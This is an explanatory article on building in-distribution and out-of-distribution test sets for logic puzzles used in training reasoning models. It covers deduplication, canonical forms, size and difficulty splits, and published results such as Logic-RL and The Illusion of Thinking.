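# Testing whether a model's reasoning carries over to new puzzle formats: the design of in-distribution and out-of-distribution evaluation sets

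## What does it mean to test a model on a new puzzle format?

Developers now train many large language models to reason through a problem in writing before they answer. Logic puzzles serve both as exercises for that training and as tests of its results. A high score on such a test may mean that the model has learned a way of reasoning that works on other problems too, or only that it has learned the puzzles it practised on, with their usual size, phrasing and kind of answer. Evaluators try to tell which by changing something about the puzzles and testing again, and much of the difficulty is in choosing what to change.

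Puzzles are useful for this kind of test because their rules fit in a few sentences and the solver needs hardly any other knowledge, so a wrong answer rarely comes from a missing fact. A program can check the answer, and the evaluator can set the difficulty. This control over difficulty is one reason why Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained their model on logic puzzles instead of the usual maths collections, where difficulty varies from problem to problem in ways nobody controls. However, deduction from a handful of explicit rules is only a small part of what people mean by reasoning.

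### One small puzzle

The logician Raymond Smullyan named knights-and-knaves puzzles in 1978. They are set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Researchers still use them as a controlled test because each puzzle has exactly one answer. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) uses them this way.

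In one example from *Logic-RL*, a visitor meets Zoey and Oliver. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight. Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

If Zoey is a knight, she is telling the truth, so Oliver is a knave. Oliver's "if and only if" statement is true when its two halves are both true or both false. Here both are false, because he is not a knight and she is not a knave, so his statement is true. But a knave cannot make a true statement, so Zoey must be a knave. Her statement is therefore false, which makes Oliver a knight. Both halves of his statement are now true, so the whole statement is true, as a knight's must be. The only solution is that Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

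The same reasoning has a compact form. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, write B for "this person is a knight" and S for what the person said. A knight's statement is true and a knave's is false, so B and S must always agree, and a solution is any assignment of roles that makes

(B₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (Bₙ ⇔ Sₙ)

true. With Z for "Zoey is a knight" and O for "Oliver is a knight", the puzzle above becomes (Z ⇔ ¬O) ∧ (O ⇔ (O ⇔ ¬Z)). Of the four possible assignments, only Z false and O true satisfies it.

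A puzzle *family* is all the puzzles that share one set of rules and one kind of answer. Knights and knaves is one family, and Sudoku is another. An *instance* is one puzzle from a family, such as Zoey and Oliver's conversation. A *generator* is a program that produces instances, usually with settings for size and difficulty. The generator by Xie, Huang and colleagues builds each person's statement at random from "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if", and a solver then finds the answer. They count about 10²⁴ distinct problems for eight people, of which roughly 30% have a single solution, so the generator will not run out of new ones.

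The generator turns the formula into English using *templates*, fixed texts with gaps for names and other details. A *verifier* is the program that decides whether an answer is correct. For knights and knaves, it only has to compare the model's list of roles with the solver's. When a puzzle has many right answers, the verifier has to test the answer itself. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, ask a model to find several inputs that make a small string-processing program print a given output, and their verifier runs the program on each one.

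Large libraries of puzzle generators now exist. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) supplies more than 100 generators with matching verifiers, and *PUZZLES* (Estermann, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2024) adapts 40 puzzle families from a well-known free collection.

### Training by reward

A verifier can be used for training as well as testing. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for training language models, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for this kind of training. The model writes answers to a set of problems, and a program checks each one. A correct answer receives a fixed reward (10 points in that recipe), and a wrong one receives nothing. The training algorithm then makes outputs like the rewarded ones more likely. Training maximises the average of v(x, y) − β·KL, where v is the reward for answer y to problem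 x, KL measures how far the model's outputs have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Other teams use different reward schemes. *Logic-RL* gives 2 points for a fully correct list of roles, subtracts 1.5 for a wrong one and 2 for an answer that the program cannot find, and scores the layout of the reply separately.

The reward for a correct answer does not depend on how the model reached it. On a two-person puzzle, a blind guess is right one time in four, and a correct guess earns the full reward. A rising score during training is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning, and evaluators need separate tests.

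### In distribution and out of distribution

An *in-distribution* (ID) test set holds unseen puzzles made by the same generator, with the same settings, as the training puzzles. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) test set holds puzzles that differ from the training puzzles in a stated way. The *generalisation gap* is the ID score minus the OOD score. A model that solves 90% of the ID set and 60% of the OOD set has a gap of 30 points.

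A puzzle is out of distribution (OOD) only relative to the puzzles a model was trained on. The *Logic-RL* model trained on puzzles with three to seven people, so a seven-person puzzle is in distribution for it. Xie, Huang and colleagues trained separate models on one size each, and the same puzzle is out of distribution for the model they trained on five-person puzzles. The Zoey and Oliver puzzle has only two people, so it falls outside the *Logic-RL* training range even though it would not be a hard test.

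*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) describes the relation between training and test data in terms of probability. If x is a problem and y is its correct answer, their joint distribution is p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), where p(x) is the mix of problems and p(y|x) is the link from problem to answer. If neither factor changes between training and test, the test is in distribution. If only p(x) changes, as when eight-person puzzles replace five-person ones, the model faces unfamiliar problems but the task is the same. If p(y|x) changes, the same text has a different correct answer, and a model can't reasonably be expected to give it unless the prompt indicates the change.

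Even with these definitions, researchers draw the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) tests in different places. Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, train small models on Sudoku-like grids with varying extra rules, and count a test as in distribution only when the model has already trained on that exact set of rules. Pang and Wang train on 18 of their 24 string functions and call the test on the 6 unseen functions their in-distribution check. They reserve "OOD" for longer outputs, more required answers and functions that change the length of the string. By Gangloff and Hůla's convention, that in-distribution check would probably count as a test of new rules. Neither choice is wrong, but the gaps between in-distribution and OOD results in the two papers measure different things.

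It is harder to tell whether a language model saw similar puzzles during *pretraining*, the training on an enormous body of text that comes before any puzzle training, because outsiders mostly do not know what that text contained. Xie, Gao and colleagues describe their puzzles as unseen data for the original model, but this is an assumption, because they started from a Qwen2.5 model whose pretraining text is not public. Before their own training began, the model already solved 49% of two-person puzzles, against 25% for guessing. It may have seen similar puzzles, or it may already have been able to reason a little, and the score is consistent with both. Hupkes and colleagues call this situation an "assumed shift" and found it increasingly common in their review of 449 papers.

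*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that none adequately reports how much its training data overlap with its tests, a problem called *contamination*. Some developers do publish their training data, as *Olmo 3* (2025) did, and *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found word-for-word copies of test puzzles in that data.

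For most models, then, an evaluator controls only the later training and can claim only that the test puzzles are out of distribution *relative to the puzzles used in RLVR*. Some studies control all of the training instead. Gangloff and Hůla train their models from scratch, and *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) fixes the range of problem depths in each phase of training, including pretraining. This makes it certain what is new to the model, but the models and data are very different from the ones people use.

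### A ladder of differences

Test puzzles can be ordered by how much of the original training puzzle they keep. Gangloff and Hůla use four levels, from a new grid under familiar rules to a rule the model has not seen. A broader ordering has six levels: a fresh instance, a larger instance, changed wording, changed rules, a new family and a new source. The examples throughout assume a model trained on two-person knights-and-knaves puzzles from one generator. Later levels are not always harder. A tiny Sudoku, which belongs to a new family, is easier than a knights-and-knaves puzzle with fifteen people, which is a larger instance.

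The in-distribution test uses a fresh instance of the same kind of puzzle. Zoey now says that Oliver is a knight, and Oliver says that Zoey is a knight and he himself is a knave. (Both are knaves.) A model that does well on this test has not merely stored its training puzzles with their answers, because the stored answer for Zoey and Oliver would be wrong. It may still depend on some regularity of this one generator. If it does well on the training puzzles but badly here, memorisation is the likely explanation. If it does badly on both, it has not learned the task.

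A **larger instance** might have eight islanders speak instead of two, which raises the number of possible assignments from 4 to 256. Success suggests that the model's method works beyond the sizes it practised on. Failure is harder to interpret, because accuracy can fall with size even when the method stays the same. A model that handles each person correctly 95% of the time, independently, will solve about 90% of two-person puzzles but only about 66% of eight-person ones. Size and difficulty can also vary separately. Estermann and colleagues let the user set each one, and a Sudoku can require a more advanced technique without having more cells.

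A puzzle's wording can change while its logic stays the same. In the reworded version, Oliver's statement comes first, the names are unusual, and the islanders are "saints" and "sinners" instead of knights and knaves. The underlying formula is the same, so every step of the deduction carries over, which makes this test unusually informative. A model that solved the original but fails here has probably tied its method to familiar phrasing, though odd wording can also be harder to read. Success suggests that the model can extract the logic from the text.

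**Changed rules.** In this variant, knights lie and knaves tell the truth, but the conversation stays the same. If Zoey were a knave, she would be truthful, so Oliver would be a knave too. But his statement would then be false, which a truthful person cannot say. Zoey is therefore a lying knight, and so is Oliver. The correct answer changes from "knave, knight" to "knight, knight". A model that still answers "knave, knight" seems to be applying the usual rules out of habit, while any other wrong answer suggests a more general reasoning error. A correct answer suggests that the model applies the rules in the prompt. The prompt must state the new rule, because otherwise p(y|x) changes with nothing in the input to indicate it.

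This change of rules is close to a change of wording. If the evaluator also swaps "knight" and "knave" inside the statements, so that Zoey says Oliver is not a knave, the formula stays the same and only the labels change. Xie, Huang and colleagues class their role swap as a change of language. Strictly speaking, a real change of rules makes a new family, since rules define a family, but it has a separate rung because nearly everything else stays the same.

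A model trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles can also be tested on a different family of puzzles, such as Sudoku. If the trainers kept Sudoku out of training, it is a *held-out family*. A general skill could carry over, such as trying a possibility and dropping it when it leads to a contradiction. Success would be evidence of this only if the model does better than it did before the puzzle training, because it may already have known how to solve Sudoku. Even an improvement could have another explanation, for instance that training taught the model to put its answer where the verifier looks for it. Failure would be weak evidence about the model's reasoning on knights-and-knaves puzzles, because Sudoku requires skills they don't, such as keeping track of a grid.

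The test puzzles can come from **a new source**, meaning that someone else wrote them for their own purposes. In one of Smullyan's puzzles, a visitor asks A what type A is and does not catch the reply. B reports that A claimed to be a knave, and C says that B is lying. No islander can claim to be a knave, so B is lying and C is truthful, but A's type stays unknown. The puzzle uses the familiar rules, but a generator that gives everyone a single audible statement about who is a knight, and keeps only puzzles with one complete answer, would never produce it. The source and the puzzle family can also change together. Xie, Gao and colleagues tested their puzzle-trained model on American school maths competitions, and called that "Super OOD". Success on outside material suggests that the skill does not depend on the patterns of one generator. Failure is hard to explain, because the wording, difficulty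 and type of question have all changed at once. Published puzzles are also the most likely to have appeared in pretraining data, so a model may get Smullyan's puzzle right because it was trained on his book.

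## How is the in-distribution test kept apart from the training puzzles?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score means little without an in-distribution (ID) score to compare it with. A model that solves 60% of eight-person knights-and-knaves puzzles has generalised well if it solves 62% of new puzzles at the size it trained on, and badly if it solves 95% of them. The comparison only works if the model has never seen the ID test puzzles. If the training and test sets overlap, the model can answer from memory, which inflates the ID score and makes the generalisation gap look wider than it is.

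The usual method is to generate a large set of puzzles, shuffle them and hold some out for testing. But a generator can produce the same puzzle twice, sometimes in a form that looks different, and shuffling does not keep these duplicates out of the test set. Using a different random seed for the test set does not guarantee separation either, because two seeds can produce the same puzzle.

### Exact duplicates

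How often this happens depends on how many puzzles the generator can make. Suppose it can make S different ones, all equally likely, and the training set consists of n independent draws. Pick one test puzzle. A single draw misses it with probability 1 − 1/S, and all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)ⁿ. For large S, 1 − 1/S is very close to exp(−1/S), so the chance that the test puzzle was in training is

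P(seen) = 1 − (1 − 1/S)ⁿ ≈ 1 − exp(−n/S).

With S = 10,000 and n = 5,000, this is 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39%. With n = 20,000 it is 1 − exp(−2), or about 86%. It stays below 100% because many draws repeat earlier ones. Real generators produce some puzzles more often than others, which raises the overlap as long as n is small compared with S.

For example, a model that solves 60% of all new puzzles, ID or OOD, and remembers the answer to every puzzle it has seen would have a true gap of zero. With 5,000 training puzzles, its ID score would be about 76%, and with 20,000 about 95%, so the apparent gap would grow from 16 points to 35. An evaluator might conclude that more training had made the model worse at generalising.

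Perfect recall is the worst case. Spiesberger and colleagues give a more realistic figure for ZebraLogic, a collection of logic-grid puzzles. They trained a model on exact copies of half the collection, with worked solutions, and its accuracy rose from 36.9% to 48.4% on that half and to 43.4% on the other half. Most of the gain on the copied half seems to come from practice, and about 5 points from recall. However, this comparison is itself contaminated, because at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set was already in the data that Olmo 3's developers had used for reinforcement learning, an error they have since fixed. Duplicates may also help a model less in reinforcement learning, where it isn't shown the answers and can only repeat one that earned a reward before.

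n/S becomes too large at the small sizes of a puzzle family. Xie, Huang and colleagues used 1,000 training puzzles for each size from three to eight people, but only 200 for two people because there were too few combinations. The same problem occurs in 4×4 Sudoku, which has only 288 valid solved grids. In *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, Komissarov (2026) trained small networks (not language models) on generated Sudoku, rejecting exact duplicates and splitting the remaining puzzles at random. With 1,700 training puzzles, the formula predicts that about 299 of the 300 test solutions will also occur in training, and Komissarov's audit found 298. The puzzles all differed because the generator had removed different clues from the same solved grids. Komissarov treats the 4×4 results only as a check that the code works.

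### Disguised duplicates

Swapping the 3s and 7s in a Sudoku produces another valid Sudoku with the same logic, but a cell-by-cell comparison would not match the two. The same is true of reordering the rows within a band of three, reordering the bands, doing either with columns, or flipping the grid along its diagonal. There are 3,359,232 such rearrangements of the cells and 362,880 ways to relabel the digits, so a single 9×9 puzzle has up to 1.2 trillion equivalent versions. The formula should therefore use the number of *essentially different* puzzles, which is far smaller than S.

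None of the 180 test solutions in Komissarov's 6×6 set appeared exactly among the 1,020 training puzzles, but all 180 were symmetric copies of a training solution. No split could have avoided this, because only about fifty essentially different 6×6 grids exist. There are about 5.5 billion at 9×9, so a million training grids would cover 0.02% of them. The audit found no overlap of any kind at that size.

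Knights-and-knaves puzzles can be disguised in simpler ways. Renaming Zoey and Oliver makes a puzzle look new, and so does replacing "Oliver is not a knight" with "Oliver is a knave", which means the same thing. Many longer statements are also logically equivalent. For two islanders, we can count the puzzles that remain once these duplicates are removed. Each of the four role assignments either fits or doesn't fit what the first islander said, and likewise for the second, so there are four possible outcomes per assignment. In a puzzle with a single solution, exactly one assignment fits both statements and the other three each have one of the three remaining outcomes, which gives 4 × 3³ = 108 logically different puzzles.

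Xie, Huang and colleagues trained on 200 two-person puzzles and tested on 100 others, so the two sets must contain many logical repeats. If all 108 logically distinct puzzles were equally likely, about 84% of the test puzzles would have a logical equivalent in training. It is debatable whether that counts as a leak, because a model needs some logic to recognise an "if" statement reworded as an "or" statement, but little to ignore a change of names.

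A model also does not necessarily benefit from a disguised copy in its training data. One of Komissarov's baseline networks solved only 49.4% of the 6×6 test puzzles, even though the solution to every one was a symmetric copy of a training solution. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles, it scored 39.2% on the originals of those puzzles and 36.2% on the rest, a difference small enough to be noise. Disguised copies seem to inflate test scores less than exact ones do, at least for logic puzzles and small models. They are still worth removing, because nobody knows in advance which kinds will help a given model.

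Symmetric copies of puzzles matter most when the training itself creates them. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) starts from 10 Sudoku puzzles and applies a new random symmetry transformation to each one on every pass through the data, so the network eventually trains on a large number of copies of the same ten. This is harmless there because the 1,090 test boards come from other puzzles in the collection. But an evaluator who made the copies before splitting the data would put versions of the same puzzle in both the training and test sets.

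### Shared parts

Two different puzzles can still share an important part, such as a crossword clue or a chess position. The best data on this overlap comes from *Chess-World-Model* (2026), which tests whether models can follow the state of the board from a list of moves. It compares 10,000 human test games with nearly 10 million training games. Only 5 test games were complete duplicates, but 22.5% of the board positions in the test games also occurred in training. In randomly played games the figure was 2.3%, which suggests that most of the overlap in human games comes from people playing the same openings. The models still got more than 99.9% of the new positions exactly right, so the overlap did not matter for this task.

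Training and test sets can also overlap when puzzles have more than one label. The chess site Lichess tags each puzzle with one or more themes. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) holds out 1,000 puzzles from each theme, and its test set needed de-duplicating because some puzzles appeared under several themes. Splitting each theme separately would be a more serious mistake, since the same puzzle could then go into the test set as a fork and into training as an endgame.

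### Making the split

Both kinds of duplicate can be found by converting each puzzle to a *canonical form*, a single standard version shared by all its equivalents. For digit labels in Sudoku, the rule can be to call the first digit that appears 1, the next new one 2, and so on. If the top two rows of one 4×4 grid are 3142 and 4231, and those of another are 2413 and 1324, both pairs become 1234 and 3412. To handle the other symmetries, a program tries every allowed rearrangement of the cells, relabels each result and keeps the one that comes first in numerical order. For knights and knaves, the program replaces names with numbers. The generator by Xie, Huang and colleagues already stores people as numbers, so renaming changes only the English text. The program must also try every order in which the islanders could speak and keep one standard version, as it does with the order of Sudoku's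 rows.

The evaluator then divides the canonical forms between training and testing, before drawing any puzzles. A simple way is to turn each form into a number with a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input. Every puzzle whose number ends in 0 is reserved for testing. All versions of a puzzle that share a canonical form are then assigned to the same set. The rule also covers puzzles that nobody has generated yet, which helps when the generator keeps running throughout training. However, it doesn't add variety, so if there are only 108 two-person puzzles, reserving a tenth of them gives a test set of about eleven.

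*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives the training and test instances of its 125 generated visual puzzles different random seeds and separate pools of pictures and 3D models. As a last check, it rejects any training instance whose spatial layout has the same hash as a test instance's.

When examples share a part, the split should be coarser, with everything that shares the part on the same side. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, do this by board position. They pretrain models on human chess games, train them further on chess puzzles, and test them on 1,480 other puzzles. A pretraining game that passes through a test position could show the model how play continued from there. So they replay every game from the first move, reduce each position to where the pieces stand and whose turn it is, and check whether it appears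 in the training or test puzzles. If any position matches, they discard the whole game. They also remove puzzles with the same starting position, so that no puzzle appears in both the later training and the test.

The standard text notation for chess positions, FEN, includes the move number, so the same board reached on move 20 and on move 22 gives two different strings. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) checks that no FEN string from its test sets appears in its training data. If those are full strings, the check would miss such pairs. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by dropping the move number, though their check would still miss a position with the colours swapped and the board mirrored, which is the same puzzle for the other player. The larger advantage of their check is that it covers all of the training, because they did the pretraining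 themselves, whereas *Exploring Collaboration* builds on an existing language model.

Splitting by group does not always change the result much. *PAWN* (2026), on estimating the value of chess pieces, compares a random split of positions with one that keeps all positions from the same game on one side. The error on held-out positions was about two hundredths of a pawn lower with the split by game. It would have been higher if the random split had made the networks look more accurate than they were. Even the split by game left positions from shared openings on both sides.

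Leaving some overlap between the training and test sets can be reasonable. *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) deliberately keeps common opening positions in both sets, on the grounds that removing them would change the distribution. A test set without these positions is no longer a fair sample of what the model trained on, so it is no longer quite in distribution. This problem mainly affects evaluators who delete the overlap from the test set. Ding and colleagues delete it from the training set, which leaves the test set as the generator made it. Where that would remove too much training data, an evaluator can keep the overlap and score the unseen positions separately, as *Chess-World-Model* does.

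A held-out puzzle can also be a near copy of a training puzzle. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (Baghal, 2026) checked for this in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets in a small maze. For each of 50,000 held-out puzzles, Baghal counted the cells that differ from the most similar of 450,000 training puzzles, ignoring the player's position, since the player can walk around freely without changing the puzzle. The median was 12 cells out of 100. Even unrelated puzzles agree on most cells, because all these mazes have the same outer wall and a similar number of inner walls. A raw distance therefore needs a baseline, such as the typical distance between puzzles known to be unrelated. In this split, which came with the dataset, 7.5% of the held-out puzzles were within 5 cells of a training puzzle, and 19 were exact copies.

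Exact copies should be removed, but deleting every near neighbour would be a mistake. Baghal also looked at unsolvable Sokoban puzzles and found that removing a single wall made 94.5% of them solvable. Two grids that differ in one cell can therefore have very different answers, and a model that relies on resemblance will get such a puzzle wrong. Keeping these puzzles and reporting accuracy separately for those near the training set and those far from it, at matched difficulty, is more informative. If accuracy drops sharply with distance, part of the ID score probably comes from resemblance to particular training puzzles.

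## How is a test of larger or harder puzzles built?

Most generators have a setting for size, so the easiest out-of-distribution (OOD) test to build uses bigger puzzles. The evaluator picks a measure of complexity, such as the number of people in a knights-and-knaves puzzle, and a cut-off. The model is trained only on puzzles up to the cut-off and tested on more complex ones.

In *Logic-RL*, from early 2025, for example, a model trained on puzzles with three to seven people solved 91% of six-person puzzles, 80% of seven-person puzzles and 67% of eight-person puzzles. Accuracy fell 11 points from six to seven people, within the training range, and 13 points from seven to eight. Most of the second drop therefore probably comes from the puzzles getting harder rather than from the size being new. It helps to report every size separately, because one score from inside the training range and one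 from outside it would not show this.

### Measures of complexity

Puzzle size, such as the number of cells or people, is an easy measure to set, but a larger puzzle is not necessarily harder. Consider measuring out 4 litres with unmarked jugs of 3 and 5 litres. The jugs can hold 4 × 6 = 24 combinations of whole litres, and the shortest solution takes six steps: fill the large jug, fill the small one from it, empty the small one, pour the remaining 2 litres into it, refill the large jug, and top up the small one from the large one. That leaves 4 litres in the large jug. Jugs of 7 and 100 litres can hold 8 × 101 = 808 combinations, but measuring out 100 litres takes only one step, filling the large jug.

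Knights-and-knaves puzzles can also be large but easy. Suppose the first of eight islanders says, "I am a knave or the second islander is a knight." A knave can't say this, because it would be true. The speaker is therefore a knight, and so is the second islander. If each of the others talks only about the next person in line, a solver can work out the remaining roles one at a time, without trial and error.

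Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, describe several other measures for a set of nine puzzles. One is the length of the shortest solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least L = 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently, it solves the whole puzzle with probability

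P(success) = p^L.

Even if a model makes each move in the Tower of Hanoi correctly with probability p = 99.9%, independently of the other moves, its chance of completing the shortest solution without an error is 88% for seven disks, 36% for ten and 2% for twelve. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so scores can fall steeply as disks are added even when the error rate per move is small and constant.

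Solution length does not measure how hard each move is to find. In the Tower of Hanoi, a short rule gives every move. The solver has to look ahead in a river-crossing puzzle, where several actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

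Search effort comes closer to what people mean by difficulty. It measures how much trial and error a solver program needs, for instance how many guesses deep it has to go before it finds a contradiction. In the harder Sudoku settings of Estermann and colleagues, the solver may have to follow a chain of consequences from cell to cell. But this measure depends on the solver, since a puzzle that is hard for a program that guesses and backtracks may be easy for one that uses the right technique.

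More constraints can also make a puzzle easier. In Boolean satisfiability, the solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list. For random puzzles with three terms per clause, difficulty peaks at about 4.26 clauses per variable. Puzzles with far fewer clauses have many solutions, and in puzzles with far more, contradictions appear early in the search. A puzzle with 100 variables and 1,000 clauses is therefore usually easier for a solver program than one with 100 variables and 426 clauses, even though it is longer.

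An evaluator who can't settle on one measure of difficulty can record several for each puzzle and change only one between training and test. If several change at once, a fall in accuracy might come from longer solutions, harder decisions or both.

### From small grids to large ones

Making a puzzle larger can change more than its size. A larger Sudoku needs new digits, so a model might fail because it has never had to place a 10. Grillo, Toccaceli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpolation*, avoid this problem by choosing puzzles whose larger boards mostly add more of the same kind of cell. They use six families from Simon Tatham's collection, which Estermann and colleagues had adapted: Light Up, Loopy, Mosaic, Net, Tents and Unruly. In Net, for example, the solver rotates tiles until the whole network is connected. None of the six has a move that makes the puzzle unsolvable, so one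 early mistake can't ruin an attempt.

Training on small boards takes less compute, but very small boards allow so few distinct puzzles that a network can overfit to them. In early experiments, networks trained on such boards did not generalise at all. Grillo and colleagues therefore set the training size at the smallest board with at least 40,000 distinct puzzles, a number they estimated by generating 500,000 puzzles at each size and counting the distinct ones. For Net, they found 176 at 3×3 and 42,029 at 4×4, so its training size is 4×4.

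Mosaic seems to break this rule. The count was 872 puzzles at 4×4 and 192,533 at 5×5, yet the listed training size is 4×4. A network could train on all 872 many times, so its perfect score on 4×4 Mosaic is weak evidence that it can solve new puzzles.

Each puzzle family has six test sets. The first uses the training size, the second and third are one and two sizes larger, and the last three have about 4, 9 and 16 times as many cells as the training size. For Net, the boards measure 4×4, 5×5, 6×6, 8×8, 12×12 and 16×16. Every set has 50 puzzles, and only a complete solution counts as correct.

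The networks in this study are small and learn from scratch by reinforcement learning, so the results are weak evidence about language models. The main one is a *graph network*, which treats the puzzle as a set of linked points and applies the same operation at each point. A larger board only adds points. At the training size, it solved more than 99% of puzzles in four families, 84% in Unruly and 69% in Loopy. On larger boards, it did much better than a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The transformer was given the position of each cell instead of the links.

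It is useful to test on both slightly larger and much larger boards, because the model that does better on one may do worse on the other. Grillo and colleagues built two versions of the graph network, one that carries a memory from step to step and one that doesn't. The version with memory did better at the training size and slightly above it. The version without memory did better on the largest boards and solved a few puzzles with 16 times as many cells as the training puzzles.

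The test one size above training is flawed, however, because the researchers regularly checked the network on puzzles of that size during training and used the results to decide which version to keep. The reported score therefore comes from a network selected for doing well at that size, so the four larger sets are cleaner OOD tests.

Larger boards can also be too hard for a model even when it has trained on them. Estermann and colleagues used the same algorithm to train separate agents on two sizes of Netslide, a sliding version of Net. The agent trained on 2×3 boards solved all of them, but the agent trained on 3×3 boards solved only 9.2%. If the 2×3 agent had failed a test on 3×3 boards, that would not have shown that it had merely memorised small ones.

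### More steps, larger numbers and more boxes

A size test can vary the length of a calculation or the range of its numbers instead of the size of a board. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) studies small networks that pass their working state through the same layers many times, and includes such splits for two of its tasks.

The first task is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes in steps. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The network receives a starting grid and a number k, and must produce the grid after k steps. Shakhvalieva and colleagues generated 200,000 starting grids and kept 15% of them out of training to test the network on new patterns. They trained the network on early steps from the remaining grids, then tested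 it 1, 2, 3 and 10 steps beyond the last training step for each grid.

In one training run, the network's best accuracy was 66.0% within the training range and between 65.4% and 65.9% on all five OOD sets, so ten extra steps made almost no difference. This may not mean the network can compute ten more steps, because many Game of Life patterns soon settle into still or repeating shapes. The correct answer ten steps later may be a grid the network has already learned to produce. Separately scoring the grids that are still changing would show how much this affects accuracy.

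In the arithmetic task, the network receives some numbers and the result of a calculation, and must find the missing operators. For example, if the numbers are 2, 3 and 4 in that order and the result is 20, the answer is to add the first two and multiply the sum by the third. The in-distribution (ID) test set has results from 0 to 101, as in training, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) set has results from 102 to 201. Neither set contains a combination of numbers that occurs in training, so the range of the result is the only intended difference between them.

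The researchers' final network solved 96.3% of the ID set and 71.2% of the OOD set. An earlier design called TRM solved 98.8% of the ID set but only 36.2% of the OOD set. The researchers also trained their own network with eight settings that differed only in how far back through the repeated passes the training signal reached. One setting ended with 99.6% on the ID set but 8.8% on the OOD set, so choosing by ID score would have meant picking it over the setting they chose for the final network. Both versions took the same tests, so a harder OOD set can't explain why one did so much worse on it. They ran each setting only once, though, so some of the smaller differences between the eight may be luck.

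The 8.8% is the score at the end of training. Shakhvalieva and colleagues also report 17.9% for the same run, the best OOD score among 40 saved versions of the network. Picking a version by its OOD score makes the test part of the training process, as with the slightly larger boards in the Tatham benchmark.

In *ViDecide*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply size tests to video models, which solve a puzzle by generating a video of the solution. A solution counts only if every move in the video is legal and the last frame shows the goal. They trained Sokoban models on puzzles with up to three boxes and tested them on puzzles with four and five. In FlowFree, where the solver joins pairs of coloured dots with paths that don't cross, they trained models on boards up to 8×8 and tested them on 9×9 boards. Each test had 100 puzzles.

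| Test | Frame-by-frame model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, ordinary test | 83.0% | 90.8% |
| Sokoban, hard test | 50.0% | 78.2% |
| Sokoban, 4 boxes | 51.0% | 74.0% |
| Sokoban, 5 boxes | 37.0% | 54.0% |
| FlowFree, ordinary test | 77.9% | 84.4% |
| FlowFree, hard test | 44.8% | 52.0% |
| FlowFree, 9×9 | 32.0% | 38.0% |

The hard tests seem to stay within the training sizes, so comparing them with the tests on larger puzzles helps separate the effect of difficulty from that of size. The frame-by-frame model did about as well with four boxes as on hard Sokoban puzzles, so its fall from 83% to 51% may be entirely due to difficulty. It did worse on 9×9 FlowFree than on the hard set, so the new size may also have lowered its score there. The further training used the model's own mistakes and corrections but also added 5,000 harder puzzles for each game, and either could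 explain the higher scores on larger puzzles.

A conventional video model, which generates all the frames together, solved 51% of the ordinary Sokoban test but 0% of puzzles with four boxes and 2% of those with five. It could only produce videos as long as the longest one in its training data. Solutions to 9×9 FlowFree are longer than that, so the model probably couldn't produce a complete one, and its score of zero there is not evidence about its reasoning.

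### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known dispute about size tests raised a similar question about whether models had enough room to write out their answers. In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that the leading reasoning models of the time failed completely once puzzles became large enough. They used the Tower of Hanoi, river crossing, a block-stacking puzzle, and checker jumping, in which red and blue pieces swap sides by sliding and jumping along a line. Each model made 25 attempts at each size.

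Accuracy fell to almost zero on all four puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near the point of failure, the models also wrote less reasoning than on smaller puzzles, although most were well below their output limits. Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

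Shojaee and colleagues tested existing models rather than training models on smaller puzzles and testing them on larger ones. Outsiders did not know which puzzle sizes were in the models' training data. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large river-crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, which would help explain why models failed at them so early. Their results show how accuracy changes with size, but not where the training range ended.

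*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, appeared within days. Its most damaging point was that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the evaluation counted every attempt as a failure. Running a solver on each puzzle before the test would have caught this.

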